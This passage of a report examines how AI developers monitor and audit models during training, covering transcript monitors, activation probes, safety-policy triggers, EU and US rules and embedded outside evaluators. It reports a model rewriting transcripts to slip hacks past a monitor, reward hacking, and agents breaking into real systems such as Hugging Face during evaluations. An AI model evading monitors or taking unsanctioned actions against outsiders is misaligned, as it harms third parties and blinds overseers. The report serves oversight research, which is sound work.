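In a harder test, Mythos Preview rewrote the transcripts to make the hacks less noticeable. With one attempt, it reduced detection by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks below the severe level. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistic because it doesn't train models against this monitor.

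The company also tries to limit the indirect pressure from acting on results by treating its monitoring and audits as a test set. When researchers find a problem this way, they build a separate, simple evaluation that recreates it. They then develop the fix against that evaluation, using training data that differs from both the evaluation and the monitoring and audits. This is a documented example of keeping a detector in reserve, although the monitor's findings still influence which problems the company fixes.

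Keeping written reasoning out of the reward has proved difficult. A technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a news report carried by Webull, the estimate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 2.7%, which Anthropic calls a lower bound. New controls are meant to bring the figure below 0.1%.

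Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on offline monitoring during training and on review before internal deployment. Offline monitoring means examining logs after the event instead of blocking actions as they happen. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report's coverage ended on July 15. One of the failures the report disclosed was a bug in the training data that led Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours instead of learning to flag them. The company caught and fixed this during training. The repair would have been much more expensive if an audit had found the problem only at the end.

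Anthropic's interpretability team now wants to use activations for more of this work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team has moved from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include catching misalignment that models don't put into words, during both training and deployment, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

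Part of the reason is that reading text may become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Better monitoring of activations would help, but making it a research priority does not commit a developer to auditing particular checkpoints.

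### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models' activity inside the company. The system starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews transcripts, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. This resembles a setup in which a check that takes little compute triggers a deeper one. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and samples of current traffic.

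The system monitors models already in use inside OpenAI rather than auditing successive checkpoints. OpenAI has studied checkpoints in research, including the work with Apollo on reward-seeking in o3. But that study compared behaviour, and the researchers chose the checkpoints for an experiment, not to decide whether to continue training.

Google DeepMind's public account of its interpretability work is mainly about research strategy, not which Gemini checkpoints anyone has inspected. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by members of its interpretability team, describes a move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, with progress measured by experiment. Google did compare early and late training in the episode in which it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, but the evidence came from the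 model's reasoning and solutions, not its activations.

### Harm during evaluations

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), they did so to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, not for money, blackmail or intellectual property.

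The harm came from the test, and developers run evaluations like this one to help decide whether a model is fit for release, so a rule requiring the first audit at release would not have prevented it. The first audit has to come before anyone gives the model tools and a possible route to the outside world. Mowshowitz adds that the events at OpenAI also corrupted part of its training pipeline, so misbehaving agents may damage the process that later audits examine.

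It is less clear that an interpretability audit would have prevented the attack. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the result, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. That signal could help stop an agent partway through an attack, but it might not be present during an audit a week earlier.

Anthropic's models have also harmed outsiders during evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so intermediate versions of a model can cause real harm.

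Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking challenge with no legitimate solution. An earlier audit would therefore have helped only if it had also used a better test.

In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The model's internet access was deliberate in this case. AISI enabled it by default at the time but has since stopped, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Evaluators had also disabled the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general release models. This is normal in tests of hacking ability, but it makes the evaluation riskier than ordinary use.

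As part of its response to its incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It built a monitoring classifier for these environments, modified to avoid rewarding the models for evading it, and has since resumed most of the training. Some environments remain paused until someone can review them by hand. This resembles an event-triggered audit, but the trigger was harm that had already happened.

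### Compute and time triggers in company policies

The large developers' first safety policies required evaluations before release and tied them to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. For example, a run that uses three times as much computing power as the last one, with a method twice as efficient, has six times the effective compute.

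| Early policy | When to evaluate again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | After more than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | After a fourfold increase, and every three months to cover progress in fine-tuning and tools |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | After a sixfold increase, and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning (both as aims) |

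These rules triggered tests of dangerous capabilities, and none required anyone to examine activations. They would also have made an odd schedule for an interpretability audit. If a run ended with 64 times the effective compute of the last model evaluated, the twofold rule would give six evaluations, at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times that compute. The fourfold rule would give three, at 4, 16 and 64 times, and the sixfold rule two, at 6 and 36 times.

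If compute accumulates at a steady rate, half of the run falls between the last two evaluations under the twofold rule, and three-quarters under the fourfold rule. Evaluations are frequent early in pretraining and sparse towards the end, when post-training begins. Fine-tuning can also change a model a great deal with very little compute. In the experiments with insecure code, some models became misaligned within a few dozen steps, which would add almost nothing to the compute counted under any of these rules. The three-month clauses partly addressed this, but a developer can do a lot of fine-tuning in three months.

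Later versions relied less on multiples of compute. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tied evaluations mainly to deployment, including the internal deployment of agents that substantially advance capabilities. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version dropped the sixfold rule and called for regular evaluation of its most powerful models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept a fourfold compute threshold but lengthened the period for fine-tuning progress to six months.

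Anthropic's policy now also schedules some reporting by calendar time. The company publishes a system card with each major release and a risk report every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) gives the same interval. Outsiders can easily check whether a report is on time, but the schedule has no fixed relation to the stages of a training run. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks apart, so more than one model can appear between two risk reports.

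Developers can also rewrite their own triggers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Mowshowitz expects developers to act sensibly when a model is clearly dangerous, but to find a way round a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. He argues that they should honour the threshold even in that case, because a commitment is meant to settle the response in advance.

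### What EU, California and New York rules require

Of these three sets of rules, only the European Union's has explicit trigger points during development. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

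Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's life. They choose these points themselves and have to justify them in their safety framework. The Code suggests defining them by:

- time;
- training compute;
- stage of development;
- who has access to the model;
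- how much compute it uses when answering;
- what tools and permissions it has.

A developer could, for example, schedule one evaluation at the end of supervised fine-tuning and another before the model first gets internet access. The second would have come before the harm at Hugging Face, but it would have helped only if it could detect the problem. If a lighter evaluation gives a worrying result, the developer must broaden or deepen the assessment and may have to repeat it in full.

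The lighter evaluations can be automated behavioural tests, so a developer can comply at every trigger point without reading any activations. However, the Act requires evaluation with state-of-the-art methods. If activation audits became standard practice, regulators might interpret this requirement to include them, although no rule explicitly requires them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, and they must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. The framework must cover decisions to release a model and decisions to use it extensively inside the company. By default, developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks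 from internal use every three months.

This requirement applies to models before release, but it doesn't require checks during a training run. It also lets developers choose their evaluation methods. A developer could comply with behavioural tests alone, as long as it described them accurately and followed its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. The deadline for reporting serious safety incidents is normally 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Neither law requires developers to inspect a model's internals or look for early signs of failure in a checkpoint, though both could expose failures sooner.

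### Outside access and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators can usually prompt a version of the model for a limited time. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. It could prompt the model through an API for ten business days and see the model's reasoning. Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

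METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dates its observations to September 23, nearly seven weeks before the summary appeared in the system card (METR, 2026). So outsiders sometimes see a model before it is finished, but one snapshot doesn't show how the model changed. Running a probe also requires more than access to prompts and answers.

Access to documents and staff can reveal more than access to the model. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, so without this access METR would have had to take much of it on trust.

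Preparing material for outsiders can also expose gaps in a company's own checks. Anthropic's first search for harmful incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which models had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the January incident with Opus 4.6, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other cases as serious.

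Some developers and evaluators now propose placing outside evaluators within companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The outside evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as how well the company oversees its AI agents.

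Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that evaluators test a developer's specific claims about its monitoring, such as that the monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect a model running without authorisation, and can themselves be trusted. Whether the monitors can be trusted matters because developers often build them from their own models.

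That proposal concerns models in use inside a company, while Apollo's proposal for training-run assessments covers checkpoints and training data. An embedded evaluator could in principle do both. Developers are reluctant to let weights leave their systems, but someone working inside the company could ask for a particular checkpoint, choose the examples for a probe and see the activations without taking a copy of the model. The developer would still need to have saved the checkpoint.

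Independence also depends on who can ask for a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. As of the August report, it hadn't done so, and Mowshowitz thinks it should for the next one.
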